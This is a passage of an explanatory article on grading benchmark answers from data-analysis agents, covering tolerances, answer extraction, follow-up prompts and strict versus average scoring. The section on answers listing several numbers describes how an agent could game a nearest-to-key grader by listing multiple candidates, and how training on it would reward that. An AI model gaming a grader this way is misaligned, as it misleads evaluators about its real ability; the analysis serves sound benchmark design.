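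Commas can separate thousands or list items. If a grader strips them before it checks for lists, fee rules 29 and 478, written "29,478", become the number 29,478. Written "478,29", the same rules become 47,829, so an agent that lists them in a different order from the key fails. DABstep's format instructions specify a space after each comma, which helps a grader tell the two uses apart. According to Adyen, the leaderboard normalises answers based on the type of the key, which also helps because the builders know whether their key is a number or a list.

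Number words and signs can also cause grading errors. Egg and colleagues mention "42", "forty-two" and "42.00" as variations that a scorer should handle, but their pseudocode has no step that turns words into digits, so "forty-two" would fail unless the function that recognises numbers also handles words. If an agent reports "a decline of 3.2%", the figure to compare could be the size of the fall, 3.2, or the signed change, −3.2, depending on the question. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses a language model to extract the figure in the form the question requires, and ordinary code to do the comparison.

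Builders can catch many of these errors before testing any agent. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numbers in Norwegian law, tested its scorer on 49 awkward answer formats and 800 synthetic answers, and the scorer classified all of them as expected. It also submitted the answer keys themselves as answers, and the scorer accepted all 916 main keys. Submitting the keys takes little work and would expose a rule that rejects its own key, but it can't reveal false acceptances. To find those, builders need to test answers that are wrong in plausible ways, such as the identifier in the table.

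How often format causes a wrong verdict depends on the task and the comparison rule. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) examined 100 outputs from programs that ran successfully but produced a number that didn't match the reference. Eight were correct answers in an unexpected format, three came from ambiguous specifications, and 89 were real errors. The researchers warn against applying these shares to their full results, because they didn't draw the sample in proportion.

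### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance should be wide enough to cover the differences between correct answers and narrow enough to exclude the nearest plausible wrong one. The rounding the question asks for gives a first estimate. If a question asks for four decimals, the key can be up to 0.00005 away from the exact value, so a tolerance of 0.00005 accepts an agent that returns 0.08123 for a key of 0.0812. It rejects 0.0813, the next four-decimal value, and anything further away, such as 0.0890. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 is 200 times as wide and would accept both.

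A tolerance of half a unit in the last decimal place isn't quite enough when the exact value is halfway between two rounded ones, because tools round ties differently. Python rounds 2.5 to 2, and Excel's ROUND function rounds it to 3. A builder can state the rounding convention in the question or store both values for the few answer keys affected.

Computers also store most decimal fractions inexactly, so an answer right at the edge of the tolerance can fail when it should pass. In Python, 1.05 − 1 gives 0.050000000000000044, so an answer of 1.05 against a key of 1 fails at a tolerance of 0.05. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which describes the same problem in pass-or-fail audits, recommends rounding to four to six significant digits before comparing. That works for rates, but rounding a total of 1284530.17 to six digits would discard the cents. Adding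 a tiny margin to the tolerance, such as 0.000000001, corrects for the storage error without rounding the answer.

The precision of the source data can matter more than the rounding of the answer. Suppose a *Treasury Bulletin* prints monthly spending to the nearest million dollars. Each figure can be off by up to half a million, so the sum of twelve months can be off by up to 6 million. If the errors are independent, the typical error of a sum of *n* figures, each rounded to the nearest *u*, is:

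*u* × √(*n* / 12)

For twelve months that is 1 million dollars, so an agent that adds up the months may differ by a million or two from one that finds a printed annual total, although neither has made a mistake. If an agent rounds each of 48 fees to the cent before adding them, the same formula gives two cents. For 138,000 fees, roughly the number of payments in DABstep's table, it gives just over one euro.

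In the income-tax regression, the question asks for more precision than some sources can supply. If the fourteen receipts are printed to the nearest million dollars, or 0.001 billion, rounding gives each of them a typical error of 0.00029 billion. The resulting error in the slope is:

0.00029 / √227.5 ≈ 0.00002

This doesn't affect the third decimal much, but the error in the intercept is about 1935.5 times as large, or 0.04. If one agent works from a table printed in thousands and another from a table printed in millions, their intercepts could differ in the second decimal even if neither makes a mistake, and at most one would match a three-decimal key. A relative tolerance of 0.1% would accept any intercept within 0.19 of −192.5, which is wide enough to cover this difference but still rejects the −198.023 that came from a misread digit. The same tolerance would also accept the unrevised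 debt total, so no single tolerance works well for the whole benchmark.

Some benchmarks set the tolerance question by question. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, bases it on how much the answer varies between reasonable ways of doing the analysis. One question asks how many cells remain after filtering. Its key is 1,374,915, with an absolute tolerance of 50 (0.004%) to allow for filters applied in a different order. LongDS-Bench applies a tolerance only where the key states one. Otherwise, it ignores trailing zeros but counts 0.12 as wrong when the key is 0.125.

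Blanket tolerances often come from tasks with less precise data. *ChartAgent* (2025) allows a relative error of 5%, as do many earlier benchmarks in which models answer questions about charts. That makes sense if the model has to estimate the height of a bar, but not if it is copying a printed figure. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* also counts a scientific result as reproduced if it is within 5%, unless the target specifies another tolerance. The norregel team instead cut its tolerance from 0.005 to 0.000001. A figure set by law is not an estimate, so the grader needs to allow for little beyond small errors in how computers store numbers.

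A tolerance sometimes only just excludes the nearest wrong answer. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions about Indian finance, allows an error of 5% of the reference answer or 0.5 percentage points, whichever is larger. For one mutual fund, the tolerance was 0.74 points, and the figure for another plan of the same fund was 0.75 points from the reference answer. The researchers therefore used the label stated in an answer, rather than its value, to identify the plan. Narrowing the tolerance to 0.25 points would have changed 28 of 1,591 scores, or 1.8%.

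Rescoring the same answers at several tolerances shows how much the choice matters without running the agents again. In *EVM-QuestBench* (2026), a benchmark of code for blockchain transactions, halving or tripling the tolerances changed none of the 20 models' scores across 10,700 results, because the outputs were either exactly right or completely wrong. Data-analysis agents are more likely to produce near misses, like the unrevised debt total. In the power-system study, a tighter tolerance rejected few correct answers and removed a meaningful share of the false acceptances, but not all of them. An agent can use the wrong method and still get a number close or equal to the key.

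## Finding the final answer in an agent's output

A comparison rule needs two short answers, but a data-analysis agent's answer is often somewhere in pages of tables, code, error messages and comments. *Answer extraction* means finding the agent's final answer in that output. If the grader extracts the wrong number, a correct analysis gets zero even when the answer key and the comparison rule are correct.

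LAMBDA, an open-source data-analysis agent, often caused this problem when Zheng and Hsu tested it for *Grading the Grader*. It is instructed to end each turn with suggestions for next steps, which suits a conversation but not a benchmark. On a question about the event rate of a Poisson distribution, it computed the correct rate, 4.4, and then added three numbered suggestions. The passage that the grader searched contained nine numbers, including the numbering of the suggestions. A program that takes the last number would probably return the 3 in front of the last suggestion instead of 4.4.

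Short answers to maths problems are much easier to extract. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) used a program that looks for a few standard phrases and otherwise takes the last number. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the program failed to find an answer in fewer than 0.1% of outputs. It may still have picked the wrong number in some of the others, because the fallback returns an answer whenever the output contains any number.

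### Ways to extract an answer

The most direct remedy is to have the agent put its answer in a fixed place. In the sample run printed by Egg and colleagues, the agent passes its answer to a function called final_answer. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has its own agent write its answer between answer tags. *InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) required a named field for each quantity and converted each final answer to that format before matching it with the key. With an answer field, the grader doesn't have to search for the answer, but an agent that leaves the field empty gets zero. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* traced most extraction failures on MATH, a set of harder maths problems, to a missing answer box.

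Taking the last number in the output takes almost no effort and doesn't require the agent to use a set answer format. It works if outputs end with the answer, but LAMBDA's usually didn't. When the answer was a proportion of 0.20, the rule returned 2, the number of a suggested step. When the answer was a confidence limit of 0.843, it returned 0.05, which came from the confidence level.

A keyword search looks for the passage most likely to contain the answer. Zheng and Hsu's version splits the output into blocks and scores each block by how many of the question's words it contains, with a bonus for phrases such as "the answer is". It takes the numbers from the highest-scoring block and discards line numbers and array indices. If every block scores very low, it uses the last block.

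The harness can also prompt the agent again for only the number, which Zheng and Hsu call a nudge. This makes extraction easy if the agent complies, but it also gives the agent another turn.

Finally, an LLM can read the whole output and report the answer. *xFinder* (2024) argued for training a model to do this, because many language models don't phrase their answers in the ways a pattern-matching program expects. But the LLM may supply its own answer instead of extracting the one given. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports that smaller models often inferred the correct answer from their own knowledge, so for numerical tasks the researchers took the last number in the output as the answer.

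*LogicSkills* (2026) had better results with an LLM extractor, which was right on 98 or 99 of 100 logic answers. Its one clear error was missing that a response had changed an assignment halfway through. A human reviewed only 15 of the 100 cases, five that an earlier check had flagged and ten others, so there may have been more errors. Data-analysis agents have more chances to revise an answer because they work over many steps.

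### Three graders on the same runs

Zheng and Hsu ran LAMBDA on the 153 QRData tasks with numerical answers. LAMBDA could retry failing code up to three times. If the harness then found no number, or more than three candidates, it sent a follow-up prompt, up to twice per task.

They graded each run in three layers. First, a program called the strict grader extracted candidate numbers and accepted a match within 2% of the key. GPT-4o-mini then read the full output of every task the program had marked wrong and extracted an answer without seeing the key. That answer counted as correct if it was within 3% of the key. Finally, one annotator reviewed all 153 transcripts, also with a 3% tolerance, and counted 72 correct answers and 81 wrong. As a baseline, they also tried the strict grader with the last-number rule instead of the keyword search.

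| Grader | Correct answers found, of 72 | Wrong answers accepted, of 81 | LAMBDA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, last number | 19 | 0 | 12.4% |
| Program, keyword search | 62 | 0 | 40.5% |
| Keyword search, then LLM | 70 | 0 | 45.8% |
| Human annotator | 72 | – | 47.1% |

A reader who saw only the 12.4% would think LAMBDA fails seven tasks out of eight, but it gets nearly half right. The 33-point gap between the last-number rule and the LLM is larger than many gaps between models. When Nie and colleagues tested 13 model configurations on a cleaned-up version of QRData, the best and worst were 29 points apart.

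The last-number rule found only 19 correct answers, which is surprising because a follow-up prompt that asks for just the number should often leave the answer in last place. LAMBDA didn't always comply with such prompts, and in the Poisson task it included its three suggestions in the reply. The paper doesn't break down the 53 misses, so it isn't clear how many have this cause.

The LLM's 70 correct answers include the 62 that the program had already passed. The LLM recovered eight of the remaining ten, which is a lower rate than 70 of 72 but on harder cases. Some of those eight may not have been extraction problems, since an answer that is 2.5% off fails the program's tolerance but passes the LLM's. Both tolerances are far looser than exact match, and all the graders accept 0.60 when the correct answer is 0.61.

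The human labels have weaknesses too. A single annotator screened excerpts of at most 100 characters from the outputs, then settled each label from the full transcript. The excerpt and the transcript led to the same verdict in 136 of 153 cases (89%). The annotator could see the automated grades while screening the excerpts. Zheng and Hsu argue that there is little room for judgement once the annotator has found the answer. That is fair for comparing the answer with the key, but the step being tested is finding the answer, and the automated grades could have influenced it. A second annotator who couldn't see the grades would have made the labels more convincing.

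The LLM grader accepted none of the 81 wrong answers, which is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate of false acceptances could still be almost 4%. Both LAMBDA and the grader also ran on OpenAI models, which may make similar mistakes.

### How the grader missed a correct 0.61

For one question, LAMBDA had to find the probability, to the nearest hundredth, that a randomly chosen loan in a dataset belongs to somebody who has a mortgage or owns their home. Its code printed the correct answer, 0.61, with a label that repeated most of the question. The code then printed the first five rows of the dataset, which has 55 columns, and this filled the output with incomes, balances and debt ratios. LAMBDA gave 0.61 again in its closing comments.

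The keyword search gave its highest score to the block containing the code. It extracted 2 from the expression "round(probability, 2)", where 2 is the number of decimal places. The strict grader compared 2 with 0.61 and failed the answer. The harness detected no ambiguity because there was only one candidate, so it sent no follow-up prompt. GPT-4o-mini extracted 0.61 from the full output.

In another run of the same task, the search selected the printed output instead of the code, and the same answer passed. The wrong number came from the code, although Zheng and Hsu attribute much of the error to the printed table. Leaving code out of the search would have prevented this mistake.

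They also ran a single task 40 times and got 38 passes. In both failures, the extractor picked a stray number and the harness didn't send a follow-up prompt. A check for too many candidates can't catch this kind of error.

### Whether follow-up prompts help the agent or the grader

The harness sent at least one follow-up prompt in 98 of the 153 tasks, and 94 of those 98 then produced an answer that the program could grade. The number of gradable runs rose from 55 (36%) to 149 (97%), and the number that passed the combined program and LLM grader rose from 25 to 70. Questions about categories needed follow-ups most often, in 35 of 44 cases, because frequency tables fill the output with numbers.

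Zheng and Hsu conclude that the prompt mainly reminds the agent to state an answer it already has. In their comparison, a version of the prompt that repeats the original question led to 70 passes and one that doesn't led to 71, so LAMBDA apparently didn't need to be given the question again.

But remembering the question is not the same as having answered it. For the 94 recovered tasks, GPT-4o-mini also read what LAMBDA had produced before the first follow-up:

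| Before the follow-up | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No answer found | 78 |
| Correct answer found | 8 |
| Wrong answer found | 8 |

Zheng and Hsu attribute the 78 to long-winded output in which even an LLM couldn't find the answer. But for many of these tasks, the output may not have contained an answer. In its first turn on the Poisson task, LAMBDA only loaded the data and asked which column to use. It computed 4.4 after the first follow-up and replied with just the number after the second. In the p-value task, another of the paper's three case studies, the first turn also ended with a preview of the data.

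The follow-ups added 45 passes. At most eight of these can have come from tasks in which the LLM had already found a wrong answer in the agent's first output, so in at least 37 it had found no answer. Somebody would have to read those first outputs to learn how often they contained the answer. If an output did, the follow-up corrected a grading failure; if not, it got the agent to finish its work, and the higher score partly reflects extra turns.

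Without follow-ups, the LLM grader missed 47 of the 72 correct answers by Zheng and Hsu's count. Some of these may not be grading errors, because the annotator labelled the finished runs and LAMBDA may not yet have computed those answers in the output the grader saw.

Follow-up prompts can still be fair. The harness sends them based on how many numbers it finds, not whether the answer is right, so they don't reveal the correct answer. A person who got a data preview instead of an answer would probably ask again too. But agents' scores are comparable only if all the agents get the same follow-ups.

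Individual verdicts were also unstable across the two versions of the prompt. Under the strict grader, 62 tasks passed with one version and 66 with the other, but only 47 passed with both. Another 34 tasks (22%) passed in one run and failed in the other. LAMBDA started afresh each time, so some verdicts changed because its answers differed and others because of extraction.

### Answers that list several numbers

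When the keyword search returns more than one candidate, Zheng and Hsu's strict grader chooses the one nearest to the key. This prevents some false rejections, but it uses the key to decide what the agent's answer was. Suppose an agent is asked for the variance of 2, 4 and 6 and replies that it is 2.67, or 4 if the figures are a sample. The reply passes whether the key is 2.67 or 4.

An agent could exploit this by listing several answers. If it thinks three answers have a 40%, 25% and 15% chance of being right, it would pass 40% of the time by giving only the most likely one and 80% of the time by listing all three. A stray number can also match the key by accident. If the key to the loan question had been 2, the 2 in the rounding instruction would have matched it, whatever LAMBDA's answer was.

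Neither problem caused a false acceptance in the study, but LAMBDA had no incentive to list alternative answers. Training an agent on this grader's verdicts would reward it for listing them. A program can avoid this problem by choosing one candidate answer before comparing it with the answer key.

LLM graders also need a rule for outputs that give extra or conflicting values. The grading prompt in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives its top grade only to outputs with the right values and no others. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), which used an LLM to grade answers to OfficeQA Pro, includes a rule for responses with conflicting values for the same answer. Zheng and Hsu's prompt asks the LLM for a single number, so it shouldn't return a list. But if the agent never states a final answer, the prompt lets the LLM take a computed result from the output, so the agent can get credit for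 a number it never committed to.

### Format failures

Requiring an answer field shifts part of the problem from the grader to the agent, which must follow the format. Egg and colleagues report that a "non-trivial" number of errors in DABstep came from ignoring the format instructions, though they give no count. Agents wrote conversational text instead of a number, rounded incorrectly, or used the wrong separator or order in a list. DABstep's scorer tolerates some variation, but it still rejects some of these answers. For example, "The fraud rate is 0.0812" isn't a number, so the scorer compares it with "0.0812" as text, and the two are far less than 95% similar. Egg and colleagues also cite research suggesting that format instructions make models reason worse. If so, the instructions could cause wrong answers as well as formatting errors.

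*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does give counts. Its benchmark has 410 tasks, each of which requires the agent to submit a complete table as a file. The grader ignores column names and column order, but gives zero if any column is extra or missing. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 272 tasks (66.34%). The researchers examined 136 of its failures and found that in 60 of them it had obtained the result it needed, then added or left out columns in the file. In another 17 it had misunderstood which columns or rows the question wanted. Only three came from choosing the wrong source.

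If those 60 tables had passed, Grok 4.5 would have scored 81%. That score overstates its analytical ability, because a table missing a requested column is incomplete, though an extra column may do no harm. A wrong number of columns also doesn't always mean a formatting mistake. In 16 of 74 tables with this fault, the agent had made an earlier mistake, such as misreading the question or the data.

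Researchers also differ in how they count answers that they can't extract. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counted them as incorrect but reported them separately from wrong answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped an average of 17% of responses because the program couldn't extract the answer or the model's stated confidence. Dropping responses can raise a score. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and gives 17 responses with no extractable answer scores 50% if those 17 count as wrong and about 60% if they are dropped.

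### Whether following the format is part of the task

Some researchers consider format part of the job. A program that reads a number from a spreadsheet cell can't use a paragraph, even if the analysis is good. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on tasks from companies, describes reasonable analyses that scored poorly because their format didn't suit the next step in the work.

The objection is that a single score then mixes the ability to do the analysis with the ability to follow a format. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures format-following separately. It records how a model answers a question without format instructions, then tests whether the model can follow instructions that go against its habits, such as leaving out a list it would normally include. The best model, Kimi K3, followed single requirements about 80% of the time and sets of three about 50% of the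 time. These instructions are deliberately difficult and mostly concern the layout of prose, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent can return a bare number. But models differ in their habits, so the same format rule can lower one model's score more than another's. A rule against extra text would especially disadvantage LAMBDA, because its own instructions include adding suggestions.

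The share of failures due to format also varies by benchmark. *OGDA* (2026), which presents a data-analysis agent, sorts the agent's failures into those wrong in substance and those right or nearly right. Failures of substance made up 68% of the total on KramaBench but only 31% on DiscoveryBench. Of the other DiscoveryBench failures, 29% of the total had the wrong format or scope, and 40% came from problems with the evaluation, such as a debatable answer key. Developers have an interest in blaming the benchmark for their agent's failures, so these shares may make the agent look somewhat better than it is.

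When a question doesn't state the required format, failing a correct answer for its format is a false rejection. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) found tasks in CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, that require an exact match but don't say how many digits to report. Another task asks for the colour of a line and accepts "blue" but not "light blue". Two LLMs that scanned transcripts for unclear format requirements caught only an estimated 25% and 45% of the cases that human reviewers confirmed, so benchmark builders can't leave this check to an LLM.

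Failing an answer that ignores a clearly stated format is defensible, particularly when another program will use the result. Builders who also want to know whether the analysis was right can grade the same outputs twice, once from the required field alone and once with an LLM that reads the full output, and publish both scores.

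## How all-or-nothing scoring treats partly correct work

An agent can follow the format exactly and still score zero for an analysis that was mostly right. DABstep and QRData each provide a well-documented example.

### Two partly correct answers

In Egg and colleagues' sample run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the question about one shop's fee rules for January 10, 2023. The agent read the manual, looked up the shop's account type and merchant category, and found 37 payments of 17 types that day. It compared each type with the fee rules and returned 32 rule numbers in the required format.

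A fee rule can set nine conditions, but the agent's code checked only five. Leaving out a condition can only let extra rules through, so the 32 numbers include all the correct ones and some that don't apply. Egg and colleagues attribute the error to two missing conditions, the shop's monthly fraud rate and monthly payment volume. The printed code also ignores the shop's capture delay, which the agent had already looked up, and whether a payment stays within one country, so these omissions may have let in wrong rules too.

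The published scoring rule gives this answer zero without comparing any rule numbers, because the agent's list and the key differ in length. Egg and colleagues don't print the key, so it isn't clear how close the agent came. Its list was nearly right if 30 rules applied, but three-quarters wrong if only eight did.

In the QRData example, LAMBDA had to calculate the p-value for the hypothesis that higher-quality drone blades pass inspection 3% more often than standard ones. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the test's baseline assumption is true. LAMBDA took the difference between the two pass rates, subtracted three percentage points, divided by the standard error and used the upper tail of the normal distribution to get 0.006. The answer key gives 0.012 because it counts both tails.

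Zheng and Hsu call LAMBDA's answer a genuine analytical error but also "statistically defensible". They argue that "the p-value" conventionally means a two-sided one. However, the question doesn't specify which to use, and the hypothesis has a direction, which is a common reason for using one tail. The difference may not matter in practice, since both values are significant at the usual 5% threshold, though only 0.006 is significant at 1%.

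The size of a numerical error doesn't reliably show how much of the work was right. LAMBDA's p-value was 50% too low, although its calculation differed from the key's only in the last step. The unrevised federal debt total was 0.01% off, but it came from superseded figures. Zheng and Hsu suggest partial credit for a correct method with a different specification, which a grader can't award if it checks only the final number.

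### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose an analysis has *k* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happens in the others. The chance that the first two both succeed is *p* × *p*, and each further step multiplies it by *p* again:

score = *p*^*k*

| Steps | *p* = 0.90 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
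| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right therefore fails four out of ten questions that take ten steps. Small improvements per step also raise the score a lot. If every OfficeQA Pro question took ten equally hard steps, raising *p* from 94.4% to 96.4% would raise the score from 56.4% to 69.0%, the two scores on extracted text.

When some steps are harder than others, the score is the product of each step's probability of being correct, and one weak step can lower it more than all the others combined. Nine steps with a 99% chance of being correct and one with a 50% chance give a score of 46%. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise it only to 50%. The missing fee conditions may be such a weak step. Egg and colleagues observe that agents tend to apply rules the documentation states explicitly, such as a formula, but fail more often when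 a rule is implicit or depends on several others.

The DABstep scores also suggest that hard tasks contain harder steps. Egg and colleagues give an example of an easy question that takes at least three steps and a hard one that takes at least six. If all steps were equally difficult, o4-mini, which scored 76.39% on the easy tasks, would score about 58% on tasks twice as long. It scored 14.55% on the hard ones. Length alone would explain that score only if the hard tasks had about seven times as many steps as the easy ones.

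In this model, *p* is the chance that a step is right after any repairs. If an agent gets 90% of steps right at first and then catches and repairs half of its errors, *p* rises to 95% and its ten-step score rises from 35% to 60%. During the fee run, the agent worked around two errors that produced messages: its code crashed once because it expected a differently structured file, and it later searched for a date column that the payments table doesn't have. The missing conditions didn't produce a message, so nothing prompted the agent to look again.

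Steady progress can look sudden under all-or-nothing scoring. As *p* rises from 80% to 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%, the ten-step score rises from 11% to 20%, 35%, 60% and 100%. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used this argument to explain "emergent" abilities, which larger language models seemed to acquire all at once. In their arithmetic tests, the jumps largely disappeared when they replaced exact match with a measure of how far each answer was from the correct string. Jason Wei, who had led earlier work on emergence, replied that for many tasks people care about exact match, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that some abilities appeared abruptly even under continuous measures, so the choice of metric probably explains only some of the jumps.

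### Whether failures are independent

The formula assumes that failures are independent of each other. Some benchmarks allow a test of this assumption because they publish both the average share of criteria an agent meets and its *all-pass rate*, the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion.

One of them is Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a task counts as a success only if the LLM judge finds that the document meets every criterion. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,235 of these tasks. The model met 90.81% of the criteria on average and passed 19.09% of the tasks. With the median of 56 criteria per task, independence would predict far fewer passes:

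0.9081^56 ≈ 0.5%

The median gives only a rough estimate, because tasks with fewer criteria are easier to pass. But even if every task had 23 criteria, the fewest in the set, the expected pass rate would be only 10.9%, assuming independence between criteria.

The failures must therefore cluster in certain tasks, leaving more of the others with no failures. Some tasks are harder than others, and criteria can depend on one another. For example, an agent that overlooks a contract will probably fail every criterion about it. If failures clustered completely, so that each document met either all of its criteria or none, the all-pass rate would be 90.8%. About 17 independent criteria per task would produce the actual rate, since 0.9081^17 is roughly 19%.

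Most of the failed documents were probably close to passing. If every task counts equally in the 90.81%, the failed documents met about 89% of their criteria on average, which would be about six missed criteria on a task with 56.

Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to have the same outcome. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of office work, data analysis and similar jobs. Overall, 77.8% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the model would succeed all three times on 47% of tasks and at least once on 99%. The actual figures were 73.1% and 81.5%. The model succeeded all three times on 79 tasks, never succeeded on 20, and had mixed results on nine, so trying again rarely helped.

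### When the two scores disagree

OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer-use tasks, also has both kinds of score. Its average gives some checkpoints more weight than others.

| Benchmark | Model | Average score | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.8% | 19.1% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Claude Mythos 5 | 92.0% | 16.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
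| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% |

Fable 5.1 has a lower average score on OSWorld 2.0 than on the legal tasks, but its all-pass rate on OSWorld 2.0 is more than twice as high. All-pass rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable because they depend on how many criteria each task has and how concentrated the failures are in the same tasks.

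On OSWorld 2.0, the models rank in the same order on both scores. On the legal tasks, Mythos 5 met more criteria than Fable 5.1 but passed fewer tasks. This reversal may not reflect a difference between the models, because the Mythos 5 figures come from an earlier Anthropic system card and Anthropic has changed its grading software since it first reported this benchmark.

*Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* shows a larger reversal. It is a version of the legal benchmark with 120 private tasks, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of the fifteen leading entries, but its strict score was 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% and had the highest strict score, 20.8%. Much of the gap between their strict scores probably comes from an additional rule that scores a task zero if the document contains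 a material hallucination, a false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Muse Spark averaged 1.68 of these per task and Astra for Law 0.03.

Eight of the fifteen entries, all from OpenAI, had fewer than 0.1 material hallucinations per task. These eight rank in nearly the same order on both scores. But their criterion rates range only from 90.5% to 94.4%, while their strict scores range from 6.9% to 20.8%, so strict scoring can separate strong agents whose criterion rates are almost identical.

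All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies differences that have nothing to do with the agents. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis test, Fable 5.1 met 93.3% of the criteria and passed 16.7% of the tasks. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from Vals AI, another independent tester, reports only 6.67% for the model on the legal benchmark. Vals AI runs a modified version of Harvey's software and warns against comparing its results with those of Artificial Analysis. A small change in the share of criteria met could explain the gap. If criteria were independent, Artificial Analysis's figures would imply about 26 per task, and a fall in the average from 93.3% to 90% would then cut the all-pass rate to about 6.5%.

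The judge's mistakes compound in the same way. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a document meets, and these mistakes are independent, a flawless document with 56 criteria passes 57% of the time, and one with 194 criteria, the most in the set, passes 14%.

Reports sometimes mix strict and average scores. For GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 questions about professional documents, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a strict score of 29.8% and averages of 72.7% without tools and 87.6% with them. The strict score shouldn't be compared directly with the averages, because it is for Fable 5 and comes from Surge AI, the benchmark's creator, while the averages are for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own harness. Anthropic also reports that it couldn't reproduce Surge's numbers.

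For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports only an average score on GDP.pdf, 85.4% without tools. The model's average on the Legal Agent Benchmark is higher, at 90.81%, but its all-or-nothing score there is 19.09%. Comparing the 19.09% with the GDP.pdf average could make the model look much worse at legal work than at reading documents.

### Errors that carry over

Later steps in a data analysis often use the results of earlier ones. *LongDS-Bench* tests this with 68 analyses of about 33 requests, or turns, each. For example, the agent might have to repeat a calculation with an earlier definition of "active user". On average, the oldest result that a turn depends on is 11.3 turns back. An LLM judge marks every turn right or wrong.

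In tests of five leading models from spring 2026, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last. A small risk of error per turn could cause a drop of this size. If each turn had a 2% chance of introducing an error that spoiled everything after it, only 51% of analyses would still be intact after 33 turns.

Some of the drop may have other causes. Agents did worse when they had to change or restore an earlier version of the analysis, and these requests can't come at the start of a task. Agents also took fewer steps per turn as a task went on, which may have made them less likely to notice earlier mistakes.

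But errors that carried over did matter. The researchers used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to classify more than 3,000 turns that agents got wrong, and checked a sample by hand. Problems specific to long analyses accounted for between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of each model's failures. The most common of these were cascade errors, in which the agent handled the current request correctly but used a wrong result from an earlier turn.

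In another experiment, the researchers cleared the agent's variables and stored results once during each task, so the agent had to rebuild them from the conversation. This slightly improved accuracy on tasks where the agent had previously got less than 70% of the later turns right, and considerably reduced it on the others. The researchers take this as a sign that resets can remove stored errors. That is plausible, but chance would produce a similar pattern, because unusually low scores tend to rise on a second run and unusually high ones tend to fall.

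If a benchmark grades only the final answer of a long analysis, one early error can leave the agent with no credit. Grading every turn isn't necessarily fairer, because it can count the same error many times. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in turn 3 of 33 and all the later turns depend on the result. It scores 2 out of 33, or 6%, even if it does everything else correctly. Another agent that makes three mistakes that don't affect later turns scores 30 out of 33, or 91%.

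### The case for strict scoring

A finance team that needs the total fees for its accounts can't use a wrong total, however sensible the method behind it. A wrong total can be worse than no answer, because it looks like a correct one. Likewise, whoever receives the list of 32 fee rules doesn't know which ones are wrong. Finding out means checking all 32 against the conditions the agent skipped, which is much of the original task.

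Averages can also make an agent look more useful than it is. About four out of five of the documents behind an average score of 90.8% failed at least one criterion that experts had written for the task. If nine-tenths of the criteria in every task were easy, an agent could score 90% without meeting any of the hard ones. Artificial Analysis chose the all-pass rate as its main measure because it reflects the high standard required of professional legal documents.

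With all-or-nothing scoring, nobody has to decide how much each step is worth. With partial credit, a benchmark builder has to weigh finding the right table against running the right regression, and different weights can change how agents rank. A grader that checks only the final answer also doesn't penalise an agent for reaching it by an unusual route.

These arguments are most convincing when people use the answer without reviewing it, but in many jobs somebody reviews the work first. A partner at a law firm would normally read an associate's report before it went to a client, and adding six missing points could take much less time than writing the whole report. The time saved depends on whether the partner notices the omissions, which are usually harder to spot than false statements.

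An all-pass rule also treats every miss as equally serious, so a document with the wrong meeting date gets the same zero as one that omits a major liability. Artificial Analysis avoids this in its hallucination check, where minor errors don't affect the score. Builders could similarly divide criteria into essential and minor ones, but that would bring back some of the judgement that strict scoring is supposed to avoid.

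The appeal to professional standards would be stronger with a comparable score for professionals. On the OfficeQA questions, people given the right pages averaged only 51.1%. Human analysts can still be useful in an office, where they would have more context and colleagues to check their work. Similarly, a 19.1% all-pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of lawyers' first drafts would pass.

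### Which score suits which decision

A company that plans to use an agent's answers without checking them should look at the strict score. If it will run the same kind of task repeatedly, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds every time is even more useful. Fable 5.1 succeeds every time on 73.1% of Toolathlon tasks, almost five points below its score for a single attempt.

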